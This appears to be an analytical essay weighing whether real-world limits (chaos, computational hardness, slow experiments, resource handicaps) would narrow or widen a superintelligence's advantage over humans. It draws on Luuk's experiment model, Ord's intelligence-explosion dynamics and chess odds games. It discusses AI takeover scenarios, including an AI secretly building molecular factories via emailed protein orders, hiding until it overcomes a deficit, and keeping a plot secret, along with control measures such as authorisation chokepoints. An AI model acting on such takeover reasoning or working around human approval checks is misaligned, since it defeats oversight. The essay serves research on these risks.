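Intelligence may still help in predicting chaotic systems, and Heninger and Johnson do not claim otherwise. Meteorologists can describe a climate without knowing the weather on a given day, and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so even statistical forecasts can fail.

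### Steering without a long forecast

Heninger anticipates the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board. He thinks this confirms that chaos limits skill. Several LessWrong commenters think it refutes that claim, since professionals score very highly without predicting a dozen bounces. One commenter says professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they are tired.

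An agent that can keep correcting a process needs to predict it only until the next correction. If a player could nudge the pinball after every bounce and bring the error back down to a thousandth of a millimetre, the error would never exceed about five thousandths, even after a million bounces. More generally, if errors double every T days and the agent corrects them every τ days, they grow by a factor of 2^(τ/T) between corrections, regardless of the length of the whole plan.

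One commenter says that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. The commenter's example is a fusion reactor, whose chaotic plasma would dissipate within milliseconds if fast but fairly simple control systems did not hold it in place. Chaos therefore need not prevent a superintelligence from controlling a system, but this doesn't necessarily give it an advantage over humans, who can also build fast, simple controllers. A superintelligence gains most from this kind of control when a process is too fast for humans and too complicated for their automatic equipment.

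Agents can also choose plans that work whatever happens. A government worried about hurricanes can stop subsidising coastal houses decades in advance, without forecasting any particular storm. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter describes an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. Like humans, it would be unable to predict next month's weather, but it would be far more capable than humanity. A limit on prediction therefore does not by itself mean that a superintelligence would be close to human level.

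Another commenter in that discussion points out that if an AI can influence someone only through continual small interventions, a few days in the countryside without a phone might undo its influence. Opponents can also correct the effects of an agent's actions. They may need much less intelligence than the agent to do this if they can react faster, and they can base some of their decisions on random numbers that the agent can neither predict nor influence.

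*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts most of the critics' points about prediction. It quotes Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, who argued in 2016 that beyond a certain time horizon more computing power doesn't help because uncertainty dominates. The paper also accepts that no AI could make a single plan for world conquest that covered every possibility. But like MIRI, it predicts that adaptation will matter more than a master plan, so an AI could still win if it learned from new situations faster than its opponents.

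That answer is convincing when feedback arrives before errors have grown too large, but much less so when an action takes years to show results or when the first mistake cannot be undone.

### Problems too hard to compute

Even with perfect data, a planner may be unable to calculate the best plan. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Every known exact method becomes impractically slow in the worst cases as the list grows. If each extra city doubled the work, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

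The technology writer Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, have both used computational hardness to argue that AI will not leave humans far behind. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In his reconstruction, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

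Gwern disputes nearly every step of the argument from computational hardness. Hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which agents rarely need. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem to make it easier. Warehouse robots that would otherwise struggle to navigate can follow white lines or barcodes on the floor.

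He adds that complexity theory, by design, leaves out differences in computers' speed and in the quality of their programs. Two agents can face the same exponential growth even if one is thousands of times faster, and the faster one may also be able to acquire more hardware. Machines already beat people at chess and Go, which are also computationally hard.

Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Presumably he reasoned that doubling the designers' ability raises the result by a factor of √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself.

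He also argues that gains can have large consequences even when returns diminish. A mouse has 71 million neurons and a fly 250,000, but it would be odd to call the mouse 284 times as intelligent. A human has 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans came to control the planet.

Gwern's reply refutes the claim that hardness alone would keep a superintelligence near the human level. But his route-planning example also gives some support to the narrowing reading. If human-made software is already within 0.0474% of the shortest route, a superintelligence can shorten the journey by at most that much. This is far less than the 1% or 2% cut in costs that he would say could give a shipping company a large advantage in an industry with profit margins of a few percent.

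Computational hardness protects people better when they can choose the problem, as cryptographers do. An almost correct key does not open an encrypted message. Even then, an intruder can often get the message without solving the mathematical problem. Gwern lists methods that leaks about the US National Security Agency revealed, including stealing keys and intercepting computers in the post to bug them.

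### Barak and Edelman on long-range planning

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman use unpredictability to argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that humans could keep control. They accept that AI may come to far exceed all humans in many fields, and that somebody may build an AI that pursues goals over several years, but they doubt that such an AI would have an insurmountable advantage.

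They divide goals by how soon anyone can judge the results. Writing software, designing a bridge and writing a scientific paper are short-term goals, because the result can be assessed on its own merits. Maximising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess a strategy for it with confidence until the company has followed it. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. They argue that for humans to lose control, AIs with long-term goals would have to be much more powerful, in several key domains, than people using AIs with short-term goals.

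They first argue that extra intelligence becomes less valuable as plans reach further ahead. Sophisticated models beat simple ones at predicting the next few days' weather, but at long range both do no better than a rule of thumb. They think the same holds for economies and societies, where many unpredictable people interact. An elaborate strategy is useful in chess, but in the real world some unforeseen event is likely to upset it. They expect AI to be most useful for planning over intermediate time spans, and an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

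Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and economists about 1. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above average, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. They consider it implausible that companies simply fail to hire clever enough people, given what those companies pay.

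The Swedish figures are weak support for this. Leaders need popularity, ambition and contacts as well as intelligence, and the figures don't separate their effects. Some of the figures are also evidence against it. Among chief executives, the average score rises with company size, from 0.4 at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at medium-sized ones and 0.85 at the largest, and pay nearly triples over the same range. All of these men were within the human range, so the figures can't show what would happen far beyond it.

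The essay's argument about forecasting is stronger, but it applies to plans that an agent must fix in advance. Much of a chief executive's work over ten years consists of shorter decisions that the firm can revise as results come in. One reader objected that scientists, whom the essay treats as short-term workers, follow research programmes lasting decades, while many companies care mostly about the next quarter. Another pointed out that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that worked.

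The second half concerns the tools humans would have. Barak and Edelman expect developers to build powerful AI with short-term goals, because results that are quick to check make better training material. They also think people may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so people could use ideas they would never have had themselves, just as undergraduates today learn quantum mechanics. Defenders could use AI to write software with a mathematical proof of security, which would remove many of an attacker's options.

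Barak and Edelman argue that training an AI for distant rewards is also difficult because each step can lead to a dead end. With a 1% chance of a dead end at every step, a system would reach the reward in 37% of attempts at a 100-step task and in about 0.004% of attempts at a 1,000-step task. This assumes that the system starts from the beginning each time and gets no credit for partial progress. A commenter on the pinball essay cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, which found that the experience required grows much more slowly, as a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the task's length. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had worked mainly in games. Developers have since made it a standard part of training language models.

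A footnote to their essay describes an awkward precedent from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program regularly beat programs playing alone, but after the programs improved, the human apparently had nothing left to contribute.

The toy model suggests when the same would happen elsewhere. If an AI finds a million options for a human, who then makes the final choice with a reliability of 0.3, the choice is worth 1.46. A rival AI that makes its own choice from the same number of options with a reliability of 0.6 gets 2.92.

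For a bridge design, this poses little threat to the human, because tests and calculations would bring both reliabilities close to 1. For a strategy with a 30-year horizon, the rival may judge only slightly better than the human. With reliabilities of 0.35 and 0.3, its lead is only about 0.24. The two halves of Barak and Edelman's argument therefore support each other at the extremes, but they don't cover the middle range, where results come too late for people to check a proposal before acting but a superintelligence can still predict them well. Human control would be the greatest disadvantage in that range, and nobody has measured how many important decisions fall into it.

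Their second half also requires that the humans' AI tools remain available and on the humans' side, and that people can approve decisions fast enough to keep up.

### One contest and many

Suppose noise has reduced a superintelligence's advantage to a 55% chance of winning each round of a contest. Its opponent has a good chance of winning any single round. Over many rounds, though, luck tends to cancel out and a small advantage in every round adds up. If the rounds are independent and the side that wins most of them wins overall, the superintelligence wins about 84% of the time over 101 rounds and about 99.9% over 1,001.

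Gwern makes the same point with chess. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, which gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. (This ignores draws.)

Small advantages grow even faster when winnings can be reinvested. A gambler who has a 55% chance of winning each even bet and stakes a tenth of their money every time will typically have about 150 times as much after 1,000 bets. If they staked everything each time, they would almost certainly be bankrupt within ten bets.

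Repetition therefore helps the better side only if it can survive its losses. A superintelligence that had to keep a plot secret through 100 separate risks of discovery, with a 99% chance of escaping each, would succeed only 37% of the time. It also matters that the rounds are independent, since an agent that relies on the same mistaken theory in every round can lose them all.

The number of rounds depends on how quickly each one produces a result. A trading program can complete 1,001 trades in a day, so even a slight advantage soon shows in its profits. A drug company whose trials each take five years could run only about ten, one after another, in 50 years. With a 55% chance of beating a rival in each trial, it could easily still be behind at the end.

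## Theory: how much reasoning can replace experiment

If a drug company could predict which of ten five-year trials would succeed, it would wait five years for its answer instead of the 50 needed to run them one after another. Slow feedback therefore matters less to a superintelligence if good reasoning can replace experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to expect it to replace nearly all of them. They guess that a superintelligence would take a week to learn to design life forms, which leaves little time to grow anything.

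### What an ideal reasoner could learn from a few frames

Yudkowsky's best-known argument about this is his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. Humanity receives a signal at one bit per second. After about five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the signal begins to approximately repeat itself. People split it into groups of 32 bits and find that neighbouring groups differ in only a few bits, as do groups that are 512 groups apart. They guess that it is a picture with four colour values for each point. They then notice that the values change less in one direction than in the other, which doesn't fit an ordinary flat picture.

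Yudkowsky's point in *That Alien Message*, according to a summary on LessWrong, is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently by absolute standards. A huge team of physicists and cryptographers could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of video. The team in the story also has plenty of time. In *That Alien Message The Animation*, a later and much altered version, humans study the aliens for millions of subjective years, so the story is about thinking longer as well as needing less data.

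Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim about a "Bayesian superintelligence", a machine that updates its probabilities perfectly. He writes that such a machine, watching a falling apple by webcam, would think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replies in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that this is wrong or at least misleading, because a few frames of video fit too many physical laws. A rough calculation supports him. At 30 frames a second, an apple that has just left the branch falls about 2 cm in three frames. Under Newton's law, gravity gets stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre, but by less than one part in a hundred million over 2 cm. No webcam can detect that, so the frames fit constant gravity as well as they fit Newton's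 law or Einstein's. Physicists chose between Newton and Einstein on other evidence, including Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

Bayes' rule shows why more intelligence would not help here. For two theories A and B,

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, however well the machine reasons.

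Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would consider general relativity, which is much easier than showing that it is true. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, discusses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable theory some probability before it has seen any data, and it gives simpler theories more. By that standard, an ideal reasoner is already considering general relativity before the first frame. Its prediction method makes the fewest possible mistakes on average over all computable worlds, so it sets an upper limit on how much any agent can learn from a given amount of data. But no computer can run AIXI, and simple approximations need rapidly growing computing power for each further improvement.

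A real AI could read a physics textbook, so it would not start from three frames. It would need experiments to learn what nobody has found out yet.

### Whether an AI could do without trial and error

In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky sketched a plan that an AI with Internet access might use to develop advanced technology. The AI would order custom proteins by email and persuade someone to mix them, forming a molecular factory that would then build better ones. *Contra EY*, a reply that a newcomer posted on LessWrong the same month, objects that the plan assumes, without saying so, that the AI needs hardly any trial and error.

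The reply compares projects that could draw on decades of earlier work with new technologies, which took far longer. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter in 143 days, and Moderna produced its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. In contrast, the first submarine to sink a warship came 63 years after an early submarine in 1800, and the first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthetic mRNA. The reply concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human hands.

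Several commenters thought these dates measured the wrong thing. One wrote that hardly anyone was working on submarines for much of the 63 years, so the delay reflects how little attention the problem got as well as how many experiments it needed. The same commenter expected that an AI that appeared in 1760 would need many experiments, but that one built now would already know about atoms and quantum mechanics. Another agreed that a major new technology would take a lot of trial and error, but was unsure that an AI would be as slow at it as people. A third, who promised a detailed explanation but never posted it, doubted that humanity would survive a year after the release of an AI that could plan as well as most accountants.

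The most useful suggestion in the discussion is that an AI could design around whatever it cannot predict. If it can't tell how some proteins will behave, it can use more predictable ones, even if the design then needs more parts. If a device needs all 20 of its parts to work, and each independently has a 95% chance of working as predicted, the device has a 36% chance of working the first time. With 100 parts that are each 99.9% predictable, the chance is 90%. Good reasoning can therefore replace a lot of testing when predictable parts are available and interact predictably. Without such parts, each untested component makes failure more likely.

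Both sides cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and says this objection has been less common since AlphaFold 2. *Contra EY* answers that the program predicted only one stable shape per protein, and could not handle groups of proteins or the other molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts both, so that answer is now largely out of date. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over decades. It shows that a program can replace further experiments of a kind that people have already done many times, but Yudkowsky's plan requires more than that.

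### What a simulator has to know already

King, the reader who debated rockets with Lee, also suggested that an AI could practise in a simulated world, as AlphaZero practised chess by playing against itself. Lee replied in Understanding AI that building an accurate simulation first requires real-world data.

Lee accepts that simulation works for simple mechanical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real cube, with some caveats. Driving is harder to simulate. By 2021, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than average human drivers, but its driverless service avoided freeways (which it has since begun to use), and the cars still struggled with unusual traffic patterns and with police officers directing traffic.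 Simulating an officer properly would require simulating the officer's brain. Lee thinks the simulator is as good as it is because Waymo could check it against tens of millions of real miles.

Some plans cannot be tested in advance. China cannot hold practice invasions of Taiwan, and no amount of reasoning from first principles will reveal how many troops Taiwan has or how good their morale is. A superintelligence might find out quickly by spying, but spying is still data collection.

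Fuel sloshing about in a tank can push a rocket off course. Sloshing follows from the known laws of fluid motion, so a detailed enough simulation would produce it even if the simulator's builders had never thought of it. Lee therefore goes too far when he says that a simulator can predict such a failure only if its builders already understand it well enough to avoid it. His stronger point is that no computer can simulate a rocket atom by atom. The builders have to leave things out, and they learn what is safe to leave out from real rockets that failed.

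In materials science, detailed calculations can take a great deal of computing time. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, but they can solve it exactly only for very small systems. With one common approximation, the computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and with a more accurate one it grows as the fourth power. Going from 100 electrons to 10,000 would therefore turn a one-minute calculation with the first method into one of about two years, and a 100-minute calculation with the second into one of about 19,000 years. Even the more accurate method is several percent off for some simple materials. A superintelligence might discover better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

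Materials researchers often use simulation as a filter. They screen thousands of candidates with a quick, rough calculation, screen those that pass with a more accurate one, and make only the last few in the laboratory. This greatly reduces the number of physical tests but doesn't eliminate them.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes a different shortage. Reed argues that even if future AIs learn much more from each example, as some people expect, this won't help with tasks for which the relevant data don't exist. Most writing about work describes it without recording the steps, so training an AI on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the text is the work itself. Some data also can't exist in advance, because customers reveal their preferences only by responding to a real product.

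Reed considers the objection that an AI could learn on the job, as people do. He answers that its developers could not perfect such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This answer is less convincing, because people can learn to fly aeroplanes even though that was not among the many problems on which evolution tested human brains. Reed also expects AI companies to get the missing data eventually by putting their systems to work throughout the economy. Those systems would have an advantage over human apprentices because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, many copies of an AI can share what each has learned.

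### Luuk's model

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a way to calculate how much reasoning can replace experiments. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, imagines an agent that chooses which hypothesis to test next. A share r of the available hypotheses is productive, so testing them leads to progress. The agent picks the best hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks one at random. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is.

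A test then succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)r. If a machine has b₁ and a human has b₂, the machine makes progress faster by a factor of

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r].

For b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Productive share r | Machine's tests per success | Human's tests per success | Speed ratio M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.82 | 1.7 |
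| 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.26 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.17 | 8.3 |
| close to 0 | 1.11 | 10.00 | 9.0 |

When every hypothesis is productive, intelligence gives no advantage. As the share of bad hypotheses grows, the human wastes more tests while the machine hardly slows down, and the ratio approaches b₁/b₂, which is 9. A larger and noisier space therefore increases the machine's relative advantage, consistent with the widening reading. But the machine still needs at least one test per discovery. If a test takes a year, each discovery takes at least a year, which is the limit on absolute pace that Lee has in mind.

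Luuk also ran simulations in which the agents explore 100 linked hypotheses. The value of accepting one depends on which others the agent has accepted, and some become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. He added useless hypotheses to most scenarios. In two of them, he also placed ten "chokepoints", where the agent must wait for authorisation, at hypotheses that many others depend on. He ran each scenario 100 times at each of five levels of b. The times below are how long an agent took, on average, to make all the progress available to it.

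| Scenario | Time per test | Useless hypotheses per real one | Time at b = 0.1 | Time at b = 0.9 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting the dots | 1 | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 1 | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 1 | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 100 | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 100 | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

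The agents start out knowing 70% of the real hypotheses in the first two scenarios and 10% in the others. Between the first scenario and the second, the ratio rises from 1.8 to 7.5, although the machine becomes slightly slower. The whole increase comes from the weaker agent's wasted tests. Luuk calls this a dilemma for anyone who predicts a very rapid takeover through new physical technology. Such a prediction requires both a large lead and a short timescale, but in the physical world, the noisy problems that give intelligence a large lead also need slow tests.

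Even a perfect agent (b = 1) needs 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Most of the difference is because physical tests take 100 times as long, though Luuk also made the physical hypotheses depend more strongly on one another.

In the physical scenario, making each test 100 times slower barely changes the ratio, from 8.6 to 8.9, but the machine's lead grows from about 80 time units to about 7,800. Luuk does not stress this result, which arises because the human needs more tests and so is delayed more when each one is slower.

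In the earlier design problem with a 50-day experiment, both sides needed the same experiment once, and the speed ratio fell from 100 to about 3. Suppose instead that the human needs 5.26 tests and the machine 1.10, as in the row for r = 0.1. With each test taking 50 days, plus 100 days of thinking for the human and one for the machine, the human takes about 363 days and the machine about 56. The ratio is 6.5, and the lead is 307 days instead of 99. As tests get longer, thinking time matters less, and the ratio moves towards 4.8, the ratio of the numbers of tests. How much slow experiments reduce the machine's speed advantage therefore depends on how many of them its judgement lets it skip.

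The same distinction applies to the chokepoints. Luuk concludes that they hold back a superintelligence disproportionately, because it spends so little time on anything else. This is correct as a ratio, since in the digital scenario they make the machine 4.9 times slower and the weaker agent only 1.6 times slower. But they add 41 units to the machine's time and 56 to the weaker agent's, so the machine's lead grows from 80 units to about 95. If only the machine had to wait for authorisation, its lead would shrink to about 39.

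### How firm the ceiling is

Luuk describes the ceiling of b₁/b₂ as independent of the environment's complexity, but that holds only if both agents' values of b stay the same as the environment grows. On the widening reading, the human's would not. A random guess finds the best hypothesis in a pool of ten 10% of the time, so b = 0.1 takes little skill there, but in a pool of a million it means finding the best one at least 100,000 times as often as chance would.

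If the human's b falls to 0.01 and r is also 0.01, the human needs about 50 tests per success and the machine's advantage rises to 45. If b and r both fall to 0.001, the advantage rises to 450. The advantage also grows as b falls in Luuk's own runs. In the physical scenario, the machine is 55 times as fast as an agent with b = 0.009 and 82 times as fast as one with b = 0.0009.

The machine's b could also fall, as the narrowing reading would predict for a domain where outcomes depend largely on luck. With b₁ = 0.09, b₂ = 0.01 and r = 0.01, the machine's advantage is only about 5, and it needs ten tests per success instead of one. Nobody has measured b for people or machines in any real field of research, so the formula can't show which of these cases is typical. To find out, researchers would need to measure how quickly each side's judgement gets worse as a problem grows.

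The simulations also leave out one of the four kinds of advantage, finding options that people never consider. All of Luuk's agents end up with about the same level of success and confirm about the same number of hypotheses, typically 9 to 12, so intelligence affects only how soon they finish. They test one change at a time and keep it only if it brings an immediate improvement. An agent that could see that two changes would help together, though each does harm alone, might reach a level of success that the others never do. Luuk argues that such planning would bring at most a modest speed-up, but the claim that a superintelligence would find new options is also about how good its final result would be.

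Another simplification is that each test gives a yes or no about one hypothesis. Luuk thinks more informative experiments would reduce the number needed only by a constant factor, but in some searches they reduce it far more. He cites an estimate of about 10³³ potentially interesting drug-like molecules. If exactly one of them worked, and every test could rule out half of those remaining, about 110 tests would find it, since 2¹¹⁰ is roughly 10³³. At one test a week, that would take about two years, whereas testing the molecules one by one could take 10³³ weeks. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so evenly. A better reasoner should be good at choosing experiments that do, but if every molecule were equally likely beforehand, about 110 yes-or-no tests would be the minimum for any reasoner.

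Luuk calls the fixed test time his model's strongest assumption. He accepts that a superintelligence might invent better instruments, which could make later tests much faster, though it would first have to build them and check that they work. Suppose a project needs 100 tests of ten days each, one after another. If the superintelligence spends 200 days developing a method that takes one day per test, it finishes in 300 days instead of 1,000. Running tests in parallel would also help, but Luuk points out that it can't shorten a single long test or a series in which each test depends on the last.

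He also acknowledges that the model is an illustration, not a description of real AI systems, and that it leaves out races between competitors, new combinations of earlier results, and discoveries made by reasoning alone. Some of his simplifications favour the machine. For example, a perfect agent in the model knows the value of untested hypotheses, which no real agent with incomplete knowledge could.

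Luuk also makes an exception for purely digital domains, such as software vulnerabilities and financial systems. Tests there can run at the speed of the computer, so a machine can have both a large relative advantage and a short timescale. He proposes to "put physics in the loop" by requiring physical keys or the approval of several people before a system carries out a critical action.

### What Archimedes was missing

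Luuk supports his emphasis on experiments by arguing from history that a superintelligence could not get from classical mechanics to quantum field theory without evidence to guide it. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Leibniz or Einstein, yet he did not discover relativity, the normal distribution or a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Luuk imagines the path to relativity as 1,000 steps, with Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. No one could have gone from Archimedes' step to Einstein's in one lifetime, because the steps between depended on work that other people had not yet done. Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus, detailed observations of the planets, and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light.

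The argument combines missing steps that required only thought with ones that required observation or experiment. Nobody needs a laboratory to invent algebraic notation, calculus or the normal distribution. Archimedes lacked them because mathematicians had not yet done the thinking, and a machine that thinks thousands of times faster could do that kind of work quickly. Luuk accepts mathematics as an exception. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. Only the planetary observations and the Michelson–Morley result support the claim that intelligence has to wait for experiments, because somebody had to look through a telescope or build the apparatus.

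Luuk gives a more recent example in the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. He says the prediction became knowledge only with the detection, because he defines knowledge as what an experiment has confirmed. On that definition, reasoning alone could never produce knowledge about the physical world. But an agent that wants to build something sometimes needs only a prediction reliable enough to act on. A superintelligence that was 99% sure of an untested theory could build a device that relied on it, which would also test the theory. This becomes dangerous for the agent when failure would have serious consequences, or when a plan depends on many such theories at once.

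### Published lists of limits

Researchers who take superintelligence seriously also list things it could not do. Genewein and colleagues write that it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they give six kinds of limit:

- physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computing requires;
- real time, which governs any experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as those on living organisms or economies;
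- the time, energy and materials that building things takes;
- incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements;
- problems that take too long to compute;
- questions that logic cannot settle.

They add that these limits don't easily show whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing. This seriously weakens the list as evidence against the view that an open-ended world widens a superintelligence's advantage, because a limit matters in a contest only if it takes effect before the machine is far enough ahead.

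Their own definition of superintelligence conflicts with the second limit. It requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and to do so about ten times as fast. No system could do this for a drug whose safety only a five-year trial can establish. A system might design a much better drug, but it would not have the trial result in one year.

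Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar list in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that intelligence works together with other factors: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and physical laws. As Reed notes, Amodei still expects AI to bring about 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade.

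Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also concedes that even the best possible reasoner would have to perform experiments, could lose games in which it started too far behind, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. The paper is mainly about what happens when AI systems design their successors, and it concentrates on the generation time, which is the time from one improvement to the next.

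Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite. This works only if the time each improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely to shrink that far, because some improvements include slow physical steps. Improving the software around a model can take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades.

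A lower limit on the generation time rules out infinite speed, but growth can still be very fast. If no doubling can take less than a tenth of a year, computers in Solomonoff's example are 64 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast. Their speed then doubles ten times a year, growing about 1,000-fold annually for as long as improvements remain to be found.

Ord warns that such a process would also widen the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind. In Solomonoff's example, speed doubles every two years at the start, so a rival three months behind is about 8% slower than the leader. Once speed doubles ten times a year, a leader three months ahead is almost six times as fast as its rival.

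## Game experiments: handicaps, larger boards, chance and hidden information

The theory so far rests on assumed numbers, but experimenters can use games to measure how real-world features affect a stronger player's advantage. They can start with chess and add one feature at a time, such as unequal resources, chance or hidden information. In ordinary chess, a version of Stockfish rated about 3549 has an expected score of about 98% against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853. A feature that lowers this score narrows the stronger player's advantage.

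### Chess with missing pieces

In odds games, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, a material disadvantage like the one Lee expects a rogue AI to have. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes a series of these games that titotal, the physicist who disputed the falling-apple claim, played against Stockfish 14 in 2023. He estimated his rating at about 1100, which would give him roughly a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning on equal terms.

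| Missing from Stockfish's side | Human's extra material | titotal's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | 30% | won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | 18% | won about half |
| Rook | 15% | won about 2% |
| Knight | 8% | lost every game |

The percentages use the conventional values of 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Removing pieces shrank Stockfish's lead, and removing its queen reversed it. Removing a rook made much less difference, and titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. He explains that a rook starts the game shut in a corner and becomes useful late, so he had to survive the opening on practically equal terms. By the time his extra rook became useful, Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material.

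titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources will defeat any intelligence, so nobody should call a superintelligence's victory obvious. He doesn't claim to know what would correspond to a queen in a conflict with an AI. He also writes that secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side, so on this point a sceptic about AI takeover agrees with the widening reading. One reader objected that a capable AI would hide until it had made up the deficit, and people would never get to play the game with the extra queen.

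Resources are also worth more to people who know how to use them. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor opponent for measuring what intelligence can do with fewer pieces, because it selects moves on the assumption that its opponent will make the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so its search does little to favor the moves a human would find hardest to answer. titotal suspected that a human grandmaster might do better against him from the same position by setting traps he was likely to fall into.

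Suppose a trap wins unless the human opponent finds one difficult reply, and players at that opponent's level find it 30% of the time. The trap then wins 70% of the time, but an engine that assumes perfect replies scores it as a failure and may choose a quiet move that wins only 10% of the time.

Volunteers have since built engines that set such traps by adapting Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the team trains Leela by having it play with pieces missing against networks that imitate human players. Each version learns from 100,000 to 500,000 such games.

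After this training, Leela still abandoned its traps when it searched for longer. It chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, and the usual method spends more and more of the search on whichever replies turn out best for the opponent, so a longer search finds the flaw in each trap. *Search-contempt* (2025), by the independent researcher Ameya Joshi, proposes exploring the opponent's replies normally for a short while and then fixing the share of visits each one receives. If half the visits have gone to a mistake by then, the search continues to treat that mistake as having a 50% chance, even as it looks deeper into Leela's own moves.

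Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the usual search | Wins with search-contempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual method, searching 25 times as many positions made the engine play worse. In the toy model's terms, the engine examined more options but judged them by the wrong standard, so its evaluation reliability fell. With a better model of its opponent, the same extra search raised its win rate from 58% to 82%. Against people online, the new method added about 150 rating points.

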